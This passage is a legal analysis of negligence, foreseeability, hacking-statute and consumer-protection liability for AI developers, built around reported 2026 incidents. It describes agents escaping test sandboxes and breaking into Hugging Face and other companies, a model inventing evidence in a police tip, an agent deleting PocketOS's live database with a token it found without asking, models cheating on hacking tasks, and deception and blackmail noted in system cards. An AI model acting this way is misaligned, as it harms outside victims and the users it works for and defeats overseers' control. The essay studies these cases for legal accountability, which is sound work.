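*Cabral* shows that California judges use the broader description when they decide whether a duty exists. Ralphs argued that nobody could have foreseen a collision where its driver stopped, because the state had marked the place for emergency parking and so treated it as safe. The California Supreme Court disagreed, citing earlier lawsuits over similar crashes and state guidance that recommended keeping 30 feet beside the road clear of fixed objects. Ralphs's transportation manager had also testified that he told drivers not to make such stops because he thought they were dangerous.

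Most of this evidence did not concern the particular driver or place. In a case about an AI agent, a plaintiff could use reports of other developers' incidents as the court used the earlier lawsuits. A safety researcher's internal warning would resemble the manager's testimony.

A court can still limit who may sue. In *Kesner v. Superior Court*, a California court considered whether employers owed a duty to people who breathed in asbestos that workers had carried home on their clothes. The court recognised a duty only to members of the worker's household, because their contact with the worker was regular and close. The organisations that downloaded Mythos 5's malicious package had no connection with Anthropic, and a judge worried about unlimited liability might set a similar limit.

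The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, would leave foreseeability out of the decision about duty. Under its section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. The *Restatement* reasons that small changes in the facts can greatly alter how foreseeable a harm is, so a jury should usually decide foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin take this approach, whereas New York judges examine the circumstances of each case before recognising a duty. A developer sued in New York therefore has a better chance of ending the case before a jury hears it.

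When deciding breach, the jury considers the risk the defendant took, not the outcome. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. By the same reasoning, leaving a hacking test connected to the internet is equally careless whether the model stays inside the exercise or breaks into a company.

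The exact course of events matters most for proximate cause, the requirement that the injury be closely enough linked to the carelessness. Courts usually ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can also fail if the chain of events was too unexpected or the victim was outside the group the defendant put at risk. OpenAI's description of the breach would help it most here, but probably not enough, because a break-in is an obvious danger of letting hacking agents reach the internet. Anthropic would have a better argument about the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A developer that tests a model on live websites should expect it to submit some unwanted forms, but might not expect it to invent evidence about a murder.

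### Dates and notice

A jury deciding on breach must consider what the defendant knew, or should have known, when it acted. A report published before a harm can therefore show that the defendant had notice. A report published afterwards is too late to warn anyone about that harm, but it does give notice for later ones.

The rule is easy to misapply because a report has two relevant dates, when the developer published it and when the events it describes took place. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach in August, so the account could not have warned anyone in July. But it describes what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, which is evidence of what they knew before the attack. The table applies the rule to some of the 2026 events.

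| Record | Date | Harm it came too late for | Later event it came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 system card | May 2025 | None of the 2026 incidents | All of the 2026 incidents |
| Alerts and observations by OpenAI's staff | May and June 2026 | The first sandbox escapes | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's announcement that it was responsible for the breach | 21 July 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | AISI's exercise from 25 July; OpenAI's training run on 20 September |
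| Anthropic's account of its first three break-ins | 30 July 2026 | All four of Anthropic's break-ins | The visa applications Claude filed in August |

A warning must describe a similar danger as well as come before the incident. The Opus 4 card predates every incident in the table, but it mainly describes blackmail, deception and a model copying itself. Anthropic would argue that a threat against an invented engineer did not suggest that a model would attack a stranger's database. A plaintiff could answer that in both cases the model harmed somebody to reach a goal. A court would probably want a closer match, because that description would cover almost anything an agent might do. The escape by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made public in April 2026, is closer because the model actually got out of a sandbox and then did more than its instructions allowed.

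One developer's report can probably put its rivals on notice too. The test is what a defendant should have known, so a plaintiff need not prove that anyone at the rival company read the report. In *Cabral*, the court cited crashes that had involved other drivers on other roads. There is also good evidence that AI developers learn from each other's failures, since Anthropic began searching its own test runs two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Another large developer would find it hard to argue that the announcement had no bearing on its own tests.

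The strength of the notice depends on how similar the two companies' arrangements were. Anthropic's July account is a strong warning to any other client of Irregular and a much weaker one to a company that tests its agents on machines with no outside connection. A rival could also argue that its models behave differently, but AISI's July 2026 finding that every model it had tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat weakens that argument. Reports that developers send to California under SB 53 give rivals no notice, because the state keeps them confidential.

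### The cost of precautions

A foreseeable harm does not make a developer careless unless it failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. American courts often explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant lacks care if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

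B < P × L

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, a probability of roughly 21 in a million per run. If each incident cost its victims $500,000, an invented figure, the expected loss would be about $10.64 a run. Suppose also that isolating the test machines and checking the isolation costs $4 a run. If this would prevent every incident, a developer that doesn't do it clearly fails the test. The developer would still fail if isolation prevented only half of the incidents, because the saving would be $5.32 a run. If isolation cost $15 a run, a developer could skip it and still pass.

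This calculation wrongly treats all the runs as alike. A model in a properly sealed environment has almost no chance of breaking into a real company, but a model told to hack something on a machine with live internet access has a much higher chance. If only 1,000 (another invented figure) of the 141,000 runs had such access, the probability for those runs would be 3 in 1,000. The expected loss would then be $1,500 a run, so isolating those runs would be worth far more than $15 each.

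Anthropic's wider search makes the average loss per run even more misleading. With four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, the expected loss is less than half a cent a run, although the total loss rises from $1.5 million to $2 million. A court should therefore compare the cost of a precaution with the losses it would have prevented in the runs where it would have made a difference.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability from information available in April, such as earlier test results and the model's known hacking ability, before Anthropic had any incidents to count. The size of the loss is no easier to estimate in advance, because a malicious package can reach one computer or thousands.

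So the formula rarely gives a figure that a jury could rely on, but it shows which facts to look for. California judges weigh burden against foreseeability in a similar way when they decide whether a business must protect its customers from criminals. In *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court (Brown)*, the Supreme Court of California explained that a heavier burden may require a higher degree of foreseeability. *Cabral* shows that the reason for taking a risk also matters. Stopping beside a freeway is as dangerous in an emergency as it is for a snack, but the emergency can justify it. The Ralphs driver also had two truck stops within about three miles, so he could have avoided the risk easily. Anthropic had always meant its tests to be offline, so the only extra burden was checking that they were, which makes its failure to check harder to excuse.

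Some scholars object to the formula itself. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu cites, argues that the law should require people to prevent physical injury as far as they reasonably can, even when a cost-benefit calculation would justify doing less. On that view, a developer might have to pay for the $15 isolation if a test could hurt somebody.

### The deletion of PocketOS's data

The incidents discussed so far happened while developers were training or testing their models. But PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car rental businesses, lost its data to an agent it was using for ordinary work. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the event to 24 April 2026.

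According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product for trying out changes, when it found that its credentials did not match. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and searched the company's code until it found an access token in an unrelated file. A single command then deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. Railway later recovered the data.

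To hold Anthropic liable, PocketOS would need to show that Anthropic had notice of this kind of behaviour before 24 April. The best evidence would be a system card, preferably the one for Opus 4.6, reporting that the model had used credentials nobody had given it, since that is almost exactly what happened. The milder forms of recklessness that Anthropic says it described in earlier cards would be less specific but still relevant, if those cards were published before that date.

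PocketOS might also point to the January break-in by an early version of the same model. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August, so PocketOS would have to argue that Anthropic should have known about it by April, having held the transcripts for three months. The argument would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have reviewed them by then.

A published warning would also affect PocketOS's claims against the other companies. If Anthropic had disclosed that its model used stray credentials, Cursor could have known too, and a company that builds a product on a model has good reason to read its system card. Cursor could have made its agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, which is simpler than training the tendency out of the model. PocketOS, a small customer, had less reason to study a long technical document about a model it used through another company's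 product.

Railway probably had the easiest precaution to take. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case of a mistake, but when software sent the same instruction, the deletion was immediate and final. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway as saying that it has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion. The speed of the change suggests the burden was small, and the delay would have prevented most of the harm whatever had caused the deletion.

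PocketOS also made mistakes. It had left a powerful token in its code, and its most recent separate backup was three months old. The founder said the company had created the token for routine work on internet domains and would never have stored it if it had known the token could delete live data. A jury might accept that and blame Railway for issuing such tokens, but could still reduce the award because of the old backup. PocketOS's contracts with Cursor and Railway may also limit its claims against them.

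On these facts, Anthropic looks less blameworthy than Railway and perhaps than Cursor. A plaintiff could change that by showing that Anthropic failed to act on a specific early warning. PocketOS also has less to claim for because the data was recovered, leaving mainly 30 hours of lost business and the cost of the repair.

### Four defences

A developer's most natural defence is that nobody can predict what an advanced model will do. AB 316 stops defendants in California from blaming the system's autonomy, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This argument is weak when the developer's own reports describe the same kind of conduct, since the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone foresaw the exact steps. It is stronger when no test had revealed the conduct. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have said with some justification that it did not expect hundreds of agents to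 cooperate in an attack. That would help explain the scale of the damage, but it would be a weaker explanation for why hacking agents had a route to the internet.

A developer might also argue that it did what every other developer did. Learned Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that would have let its crew hear the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Abungu cites later decisions from New Jersey and New York that reached the same conclusion.

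Industry custom is still evidence of what is reasonable. OpenAI told California that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. That reply would better support a defence based on custom if OpenAI also showed that the other laboratories had taken no better precautions. A company's own practice can also undermine this defence, and OpenAI's existing monitoring of its coding agents might do so.

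The third defence is that someone else's act was to blame. In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol*, which the court discussed in *Cabral*, an officer pulled a car over into the median of a freeway, where a pickup truck drifted out of its lane and hit it. The truck driver's carelessness did not excuse the officer, because careless drivers were one of the main dangers the officer had a duty to guard against. Exposed passwords are a similar danger for anyone testing hacking agents. OpenAI would therefore struggle to escape liability by blaming the Hugging Face users who had left their credentials online. Anthropic would also struggle to put all the blame on Irregular for a faulty connection that Anthropic could have checked.

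An older case, *Richards v. Stanley*, is more helpful to defendants. A car's owner left the key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured someone by driving badly. The court held that the owner had no duty to protect the victim from the thief. The comparison to the thief works better for a human criminal who steals or misuses a model than for a developer's own agent. A thief is an independent person whom the victim can sue, while an agent is a model that the developer chose to build and run, and the victim can't sue it.

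The bar on recovering purely economic losses is likely to be the most effective of these defences. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, the 2019 decision cited in California's jury instruction, local businesses sued over income they lost after the leak drove residents away. The court held that foreseeability alone did not create a duty to them, so even perfect evidence of notice would not help a plaintiff in that position.

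This defence could defeat many claims over break-ins. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also worked on the 2024 article with van der Merwe, imagines a model that repeatedly gets into someone's online database. The model damages nothing, but the owner has to spend a great deal to understand the threat and guard against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently gives the owner no remedy. Hugging Face's position closely resembles that owner's. The car rental businesses that depended on PocketOS would probably be in a worse position, since the agent touched nothing of theirs except, perhaps, their data.

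He would fill this gap with a new duty on developers to take care that their agents do not do anything that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. In support, he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a 2023 decision of New York's highest court. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, whose loss was purely financial. The court let the claim against the bank proceed because the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. If courts accepted the comparison, a system card describing a model's deceptions would be evidence that the developer knew of the risk, as a bad reference in an employee's file would be for an employer.

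Such a duty could expose developers to claims from an unlimited number of people. Ramakrishnan tries to limit this exposure by requiring that the AI's conduct be seriously wrongful if a human did it. In fraud cases, he is confident of the duty only where the victim reasonably believed what the model said. But a California judge would also have to explain why an AI agent's victim should be compensated when the businesses near the gas leak were not.

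### Proposals for changing the tests

Abungu wants courts to make it easier for people physically injured by autonomous agents to establish a duty of care. Judges would accept as a general proposition that such agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or goals that conflict with human intentions. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a developer could show that a particular injury was unforeseeable.

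Abungu justifies this on the ground that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler models whose workings people can follow, but they prefer complex ones because these perform better. They also choose to give a model a goal and let it work out how to reach it. He argues that they should not benefit from the unpredictability these choices create.

Abungu considers the reply that such systems are inherently opaque, and answers that their opacity still comes from design decisions. That answer seems hasty, because no simple, transparent model can do what Claude or GPT-6 Astra does, so the developer's choice was whether to build such a system at all. A developer can fairly be held responsible for that choice, but it is more a reason for care in testing and release than proof that a safer design was available. Abungu also rejects the argument that companies show they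 take the problem seriously by spending money on research into how models work, since in his view they treat that research as secondary to performance. His proposal covers only personal injury, and none of the break-ins of 2026 is known to have injured anybody.

Ramakrishnan would change how plaintiffs prove breach. Under his malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for either side. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety.

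The idea comes from product liability, where many states let a plaintiff rely on an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect. It also extends the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. Ramakrishnan's main reason is that plaintiffs lack expert help, because the people who understand advanced models mostly work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access.

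The doctrine could greatly help a victim of the Hugging Face breach. The best evidence of carelessness is in OpenAI's internal records from May to July, which are not public. The case could reach a jury without them, because the attack itself is well documented and would plainly be a crime if people had carried it out.

AI developers' reports weaken the inference on which the doctrine rests. A barrel that falls out of a warehouse window suggests carelessness because barrels do not usually fall when people handle them properly. System cards show that models from every major developer sometimes deceive people or exceed their instructions, even after extensive testing. A developer could argue that misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would work better for failures of containment, because a careful company can keep a test off the internet. Applying the doctrine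 would leave the economic loss rule in place unless courts also adopted Ramakrishnan's new duty. Neither proposal is law in any American state.

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* starts from the problem that people cannot instinctively predict how an AI system will behave, because it can sound human while working very differently. The developer has the best chance of foreseeing harms because it can test the system, but the present rules give it little incentive to do so, since a harm it never investigated is easier to call unforeseeable.

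Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not make decisions with a significant chance of harming people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, with data and code that others can check. It could also show that it reviews new uses before allowing them and that independent testers have examined the model on a representative sample of real uses.

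The second presumption seems too broad. It would count against AI in medicine and driving, where a system might harm fewer people than the humans it replaced. The standard for rebutting it is also very high, and even OpenAI's simulation based on real coding tasks would probably not meet it, because the tasks all came from OpenAI's own staff. Developers also seem to have investigated more in 2026 than the paradox predicts, since Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without a legal order.

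Still, Rane's proposal addresses a real problem with the rule of dates. A frank system card is evidence under ordinary negligence law that the developer knew of a danger, and Rane's rules would also make it part of the developer's defence. A court would then have to prevent a company from excusing a reckless release just by describing the danger in detail beforehand.

### Florida's claim that OpenAI knew

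The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concerns harm from conversations with ChatGPT. It alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters, and that OpenAI pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The state is suing for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance, and wants Altman held personally liable. It would have to prove these allegations, including that OpenAI knew of the danger.

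The complaint relies heavily on contrasts between what OpenAI told the public and what the state says was true. For example, it quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and says that advertisements for ChatGPT did not disclose that it could make mistakes. It cites a magazine article based on more than a hundred interviews to support its account of Altman's attitude to safety. The Florida Attorney General pleads the company's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief, as California later did.

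Public statements are easy to quote and date, but an advertisement that calls a product safe does not show what the company knew. To prove knowledge, Florida would need evidence such as a test result or staff warning that described a danger to vulnerable users and came before a particular injury. System cards might supply some of this evidence. The reports about hacking agents would not help much, because hacking gives little reason to expect that a chatbot will encourage someone to kill himself. Florida also sued seven weeks before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach.

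Courts have only begun to rule on such suits. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida decided motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned another company's chatbot. Abungu cites that decision as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products. If that trend continues, injured users may be able to rely on product liability, in which foreseeability has a different and less central role than in negligence.

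## Knowledge, intent and unauthorised access

A developer can be liable in negligence for a break-in that nobody at the company knew about, because liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. Someone who sues under a hacking statute must prove that the defendant accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally. That is hard to show when the agents chose the target themselves and the company says it found out about a week after the attack.

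The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, says the Act applies to "whoever … intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Violations are crimes, but victims with qualifying losses can also sue. Section 502 of California's Penal Code is broader because it covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes it "to be accessed".

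A person acts intentionally, roughly, if they aim at a result, and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain. Hugging Face's own chief executive believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent, so a federal claim over that breach would be weak from the outset. The Indian Express reported that several law firms told their clients that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. Section 502 suits a claim against a developer better, because a company can cause access without any employee touching the victim's computer.

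Both statutes also require the access to be unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from off-limits parts of a computer, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". The Hugging Face agents used other people's credentials and software flaws to reach private systems, so their access was unauthorised under any interpretation. Claude's retrieval of Georgia's voter statistics may not have been unauthorised, if the state is right that the data was free to the public.

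### The nonprofit's suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the alleged violations of section 502. LASST claims, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to access them, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", which roughly means malicious code.

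LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it, so it used California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law, but the plaintiff must show its own injury. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims it was injured because its staff took dozens of hours from other projects to explain the breach to officials, advocacy groups and the public.

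OpenAI could respond that explaining the dangers of AI is an AI safety group's normal work. The California Supreme Court has accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the UCL, though not time spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST therefore plausibly has standing, but it may have to show which projects its staff put aside and why.

The complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the complaint as alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were "running amok without proper safeguards".

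Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own August report and the METR analysis. The complaint recounts how the agents escaped to the internet in May and took over the package server in June, and how OpenAI decided to resume testing on 7 July. LASST adds that OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges that OpenAI then failed to supervise the agents carefully. These facts support a negligence claim, but they are weaker evidence of knowledge, because a laboratory has to remove such classifiers to measure how well a model can hack, and can do so while believing that its sandbox will contain the model.

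*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is not seeking damages. LASST wants an injunction, including an order against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation. An order in those words would have the same weakness as the hacking claim, since it would not clearly forbid another escape that nobody at OpenAI knew about. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (The Pulse of NH) reports that the suit also seeks changes to what LASST calls unsafe development practices. An order requiring those changes could address the conditions that allow escapes. LASST argues separately that OpenAI behaves unfairly by leaving others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions, and that claim could survive even if the hacking claim fails.

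OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the company has also pointed out that it published a technical report, slowed its development of AI and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps came after the breach, so they cannot show what OpenAI knew in July. They are more relevant to whether a court needs to order anything now. LASST argues that a court order is needed, citing later disclosures about RubyGems and Australian government websites as signs that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again. The press had reported no ruling by 4 December 2026.

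### Agents with a user and agents without one

A federal appeals court has considered who is accessing a website when an AI agent visits it. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can carry out tasks such as shopping. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The user's browser makes every request to Amazon.

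Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

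The judges reasoned that "whoever" in the CFAA means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had argued in a brief that Perplexity itself accessed nothing. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with an assistant. It reached the same result under section 502 because that statute still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

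The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then amended its suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December, the judge had cut some of the amended suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

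This ruling would give OpenAI little help on the question of who accessed Hugging Face. No customer had instructed the agents. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was its user, since OpenAI set the tasks and launched the runs. The agents also acted much more independently than Perplexity's assistant, which the court described as unable to "operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog on AI litigation). Ropes & Gray considers it an open question how courts will treat agents that contact other companies' servers directly or act with more autonomy.

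But the word "tool" creates a problem for LASST's claim that the agents acted knowingly. The complaint quotes one agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written that, a court might well treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. A tool has no knowledge to attribute to the company, so the agent's written reasoning would be closer to a log file that nobody at OpenAI had read. LASST would then have to rely on what people at the company knew. A California state court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of section 502, and it could decide that an agent able to recognise hacking is more than a tool, though no court appears to have done so yet.

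Some agents fall between these two cases because they have a user, but the user never asked for the access. One example is the OpenAI model that used a stranger's API key while looking for earnings figures. If a court extended the Perplexity reasoning to that case, the user would have unknowingly accessed the service. The key's owner might then have no claim against anyone under either statute. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look closely at what the software's provider does. He thinks a provider that crosses some "currently invisible line" will become the one legally responsible for the access.

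### Whether AB 316 can supply the missing knowledge

LASST tries to use AB 316 to hold OpenAI responsible for what the agents did. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. LASST argues in the complaint that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, and "it is thus responsible".

AB 316 stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but a plaintiff under section 502 must prove knowledge before the defendant needs a defence at all. Suppose one manager reads a message that an agent is breaking into a company and lets the run continue, while another approves a similar run with no sign of trouble. Neither manager's employer could blame the agent's autonomy, but only the first manager knew about a break-in, and AB 316 does not treat the second as having known.

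LASST could reply that "we didn't know" is often another way of saying that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack because the agents planned it themselves, and if that is enough to defeat the claim, AB 316 would seem to have no effect in hacking cases. This argument has some force, but AB 316 would at least prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, and not the company, carried out the access. The plaintiff would still have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew, which is difficult.

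AB 316 leaves open defences on causation, foreseeability and shared fault. These also suggest that the legislature did not want developers to be liable for whatever their systems do, since the defences would then be mostly pointless. LASST may have a further difficulty because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could say that its agents harmed Hugging Face rather than LASST. AB 316 is a state law, so it cannot change what a plaintiff must prove under the federal CFAA.

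Whitmer told POLITICO that his theory would also apply to other AI companies' incidents. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### When a warning becomes knowledge

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind between carelessness and intent. The table applies them to whoever approved OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July.

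| State of mind | What that person would have thought | Where it could lead |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did not realise that agents might attack a company, but should have | A negligence claim |
| Recklessness | Realised that there was a serious risk and went ahead without good reason | A negligence claim, perhaps with punitive damages |
| Wilful blindness | Believed that an attack was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out | Courts often treat this as knowledge |
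| Knowledge | Was practically certain that agents would enter other people's computers | A claim under section 502 |
| Intent | Wanted them to do so | A claim under the CFAA |

A plaintiff would argue that the earlier incidents had moved OpenAI well down this table. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over a server, and the company then launched tens of thousands more on the same kind of test. The plaintiff need not show that anyone expected Hugging Face in particular to be the victim. Someone who releases a self-spreading program knows that it will enter other people's computers, even if they don't know whose.

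Published test results could strengthen this argument for later runs. In AISI's simulation, the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2 percent of runs. If that rate held on the real internet and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack in 20 runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.292)^20 ≈ 0.999

or 99.9 percent. A developer that had read AISI's results and ran the same exercise 20 times with a live connection could hardly say it was not practically certain of an attack.

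The developer has two good replies. First, courts may require knowledge about a particular run. A large construction company can be practically certain that some of its workers will be hurt over the next ten years, yet nobody would say that it knowingly injures them. Second, and more importantly, the calculation assumes that the agents have a live connection to outside systems. A developer may know that its agents will try to attack something and still believe that they cannot reach those systems.

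OpenAI's best answer about 7 July is that staff believed the next run would stay contained. OpenAI had closed the route the agents had used, which proves that it knew about the earlier escape but also gave staff a reason for that belief. The observations in May are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they first appear. The internet access that staff saw broke OpenAI's rules, but opening a public web page does not involve breaking into anyone's computer. Staff could therefore have known about that access without knowing that agents were using strangers' credentials.

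On the published facts, the restart looks careless and possibly reckless, but it probably did not amount to knowing access. LASST would have a much better case if internal messages showed that someone had warned before 7 July that the new server had similar flaws, or had seen the stolen credentials on the message board on 10 July and let the agents carry on. OpenAI says it found out only after the attack had ended.

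Wilful blindness is meant for defendants who deliberately avoid knowing. Without it, a developer could reduce its liability under section 502 by monitoring its agents less. LASST could cite OpenAI's lighter monitoring of its research tests as evidence of wilful blindness. But leaving a gap in monitoring is different from deliberately avoiding bad news, and a busy company can lose track of a warning unintentionally. California's allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns would be more useful to LASST, if the state can prove it.

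Knowledge is easier to show once a run has visibly gone wrong. California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the escape on 20 September but the run continued for another two hours. If a person had read the alert and decided to wait, the company would have known about everything the agent went on to do. If nobody had read it, a court would have to decide whether an automated detection counts as the company's knowledge. That is much the same question as whether an agent's reasoning counts. Even if the company knew, querying an outside chatbot may not have been unauthorised access.

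The break-ins by Anthropic's models fit the hacking statutes less well than those by OpenAI's. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access because it believed this, so it can hardly have known that they were entering real companies' systems. Repeating the mistake after July would be much harder to excuse, but it would still be a failure to check the models' internet connection, so a plaintiff would have a better case for negligence than for hacking.

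## Consumer protection and public nuisance claims

Lawsuits for negligence or hacking usually need a victim who is willing to sue, and Hugging Face is not. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI on the public's behalf under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and for public nuisance. He does not need a willing victim for these claims, nor does he have to show that the state itself lost anything. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the filing in November 2026.

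The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which they say hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. California's suit is instead about tests in which no customer took part, so the state has to explain how the tests deceived or endangered the public.

### What OpenAI said about its testing

The UCL prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each of those words is a separate ground for suing. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case, where the victim must have relied on a statement that the defendant knew to be false. Under the UCL, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Even a true statement can be misleading if it leaves out something that would change how people understood it.

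The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop models from breaking out. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances without quoting or dating them. The exact words will matter because courts usually disregard vague claims, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously. A claim of constant oversight is more specific, and a court could check it against OpenAI's logs.

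OpenAI's reports contradict the paraphrased assurances fairly directly. Its agents were escaping their sandboxes in May 2026, and in June its on-call staff saw signs of trouble and let a test continue. If the company was still promising constant oversight in June, the state has a good argument that the promise was misleading. The argument is weaker for a statement made after 26 August, because OpenAI had by then published most of these facts.

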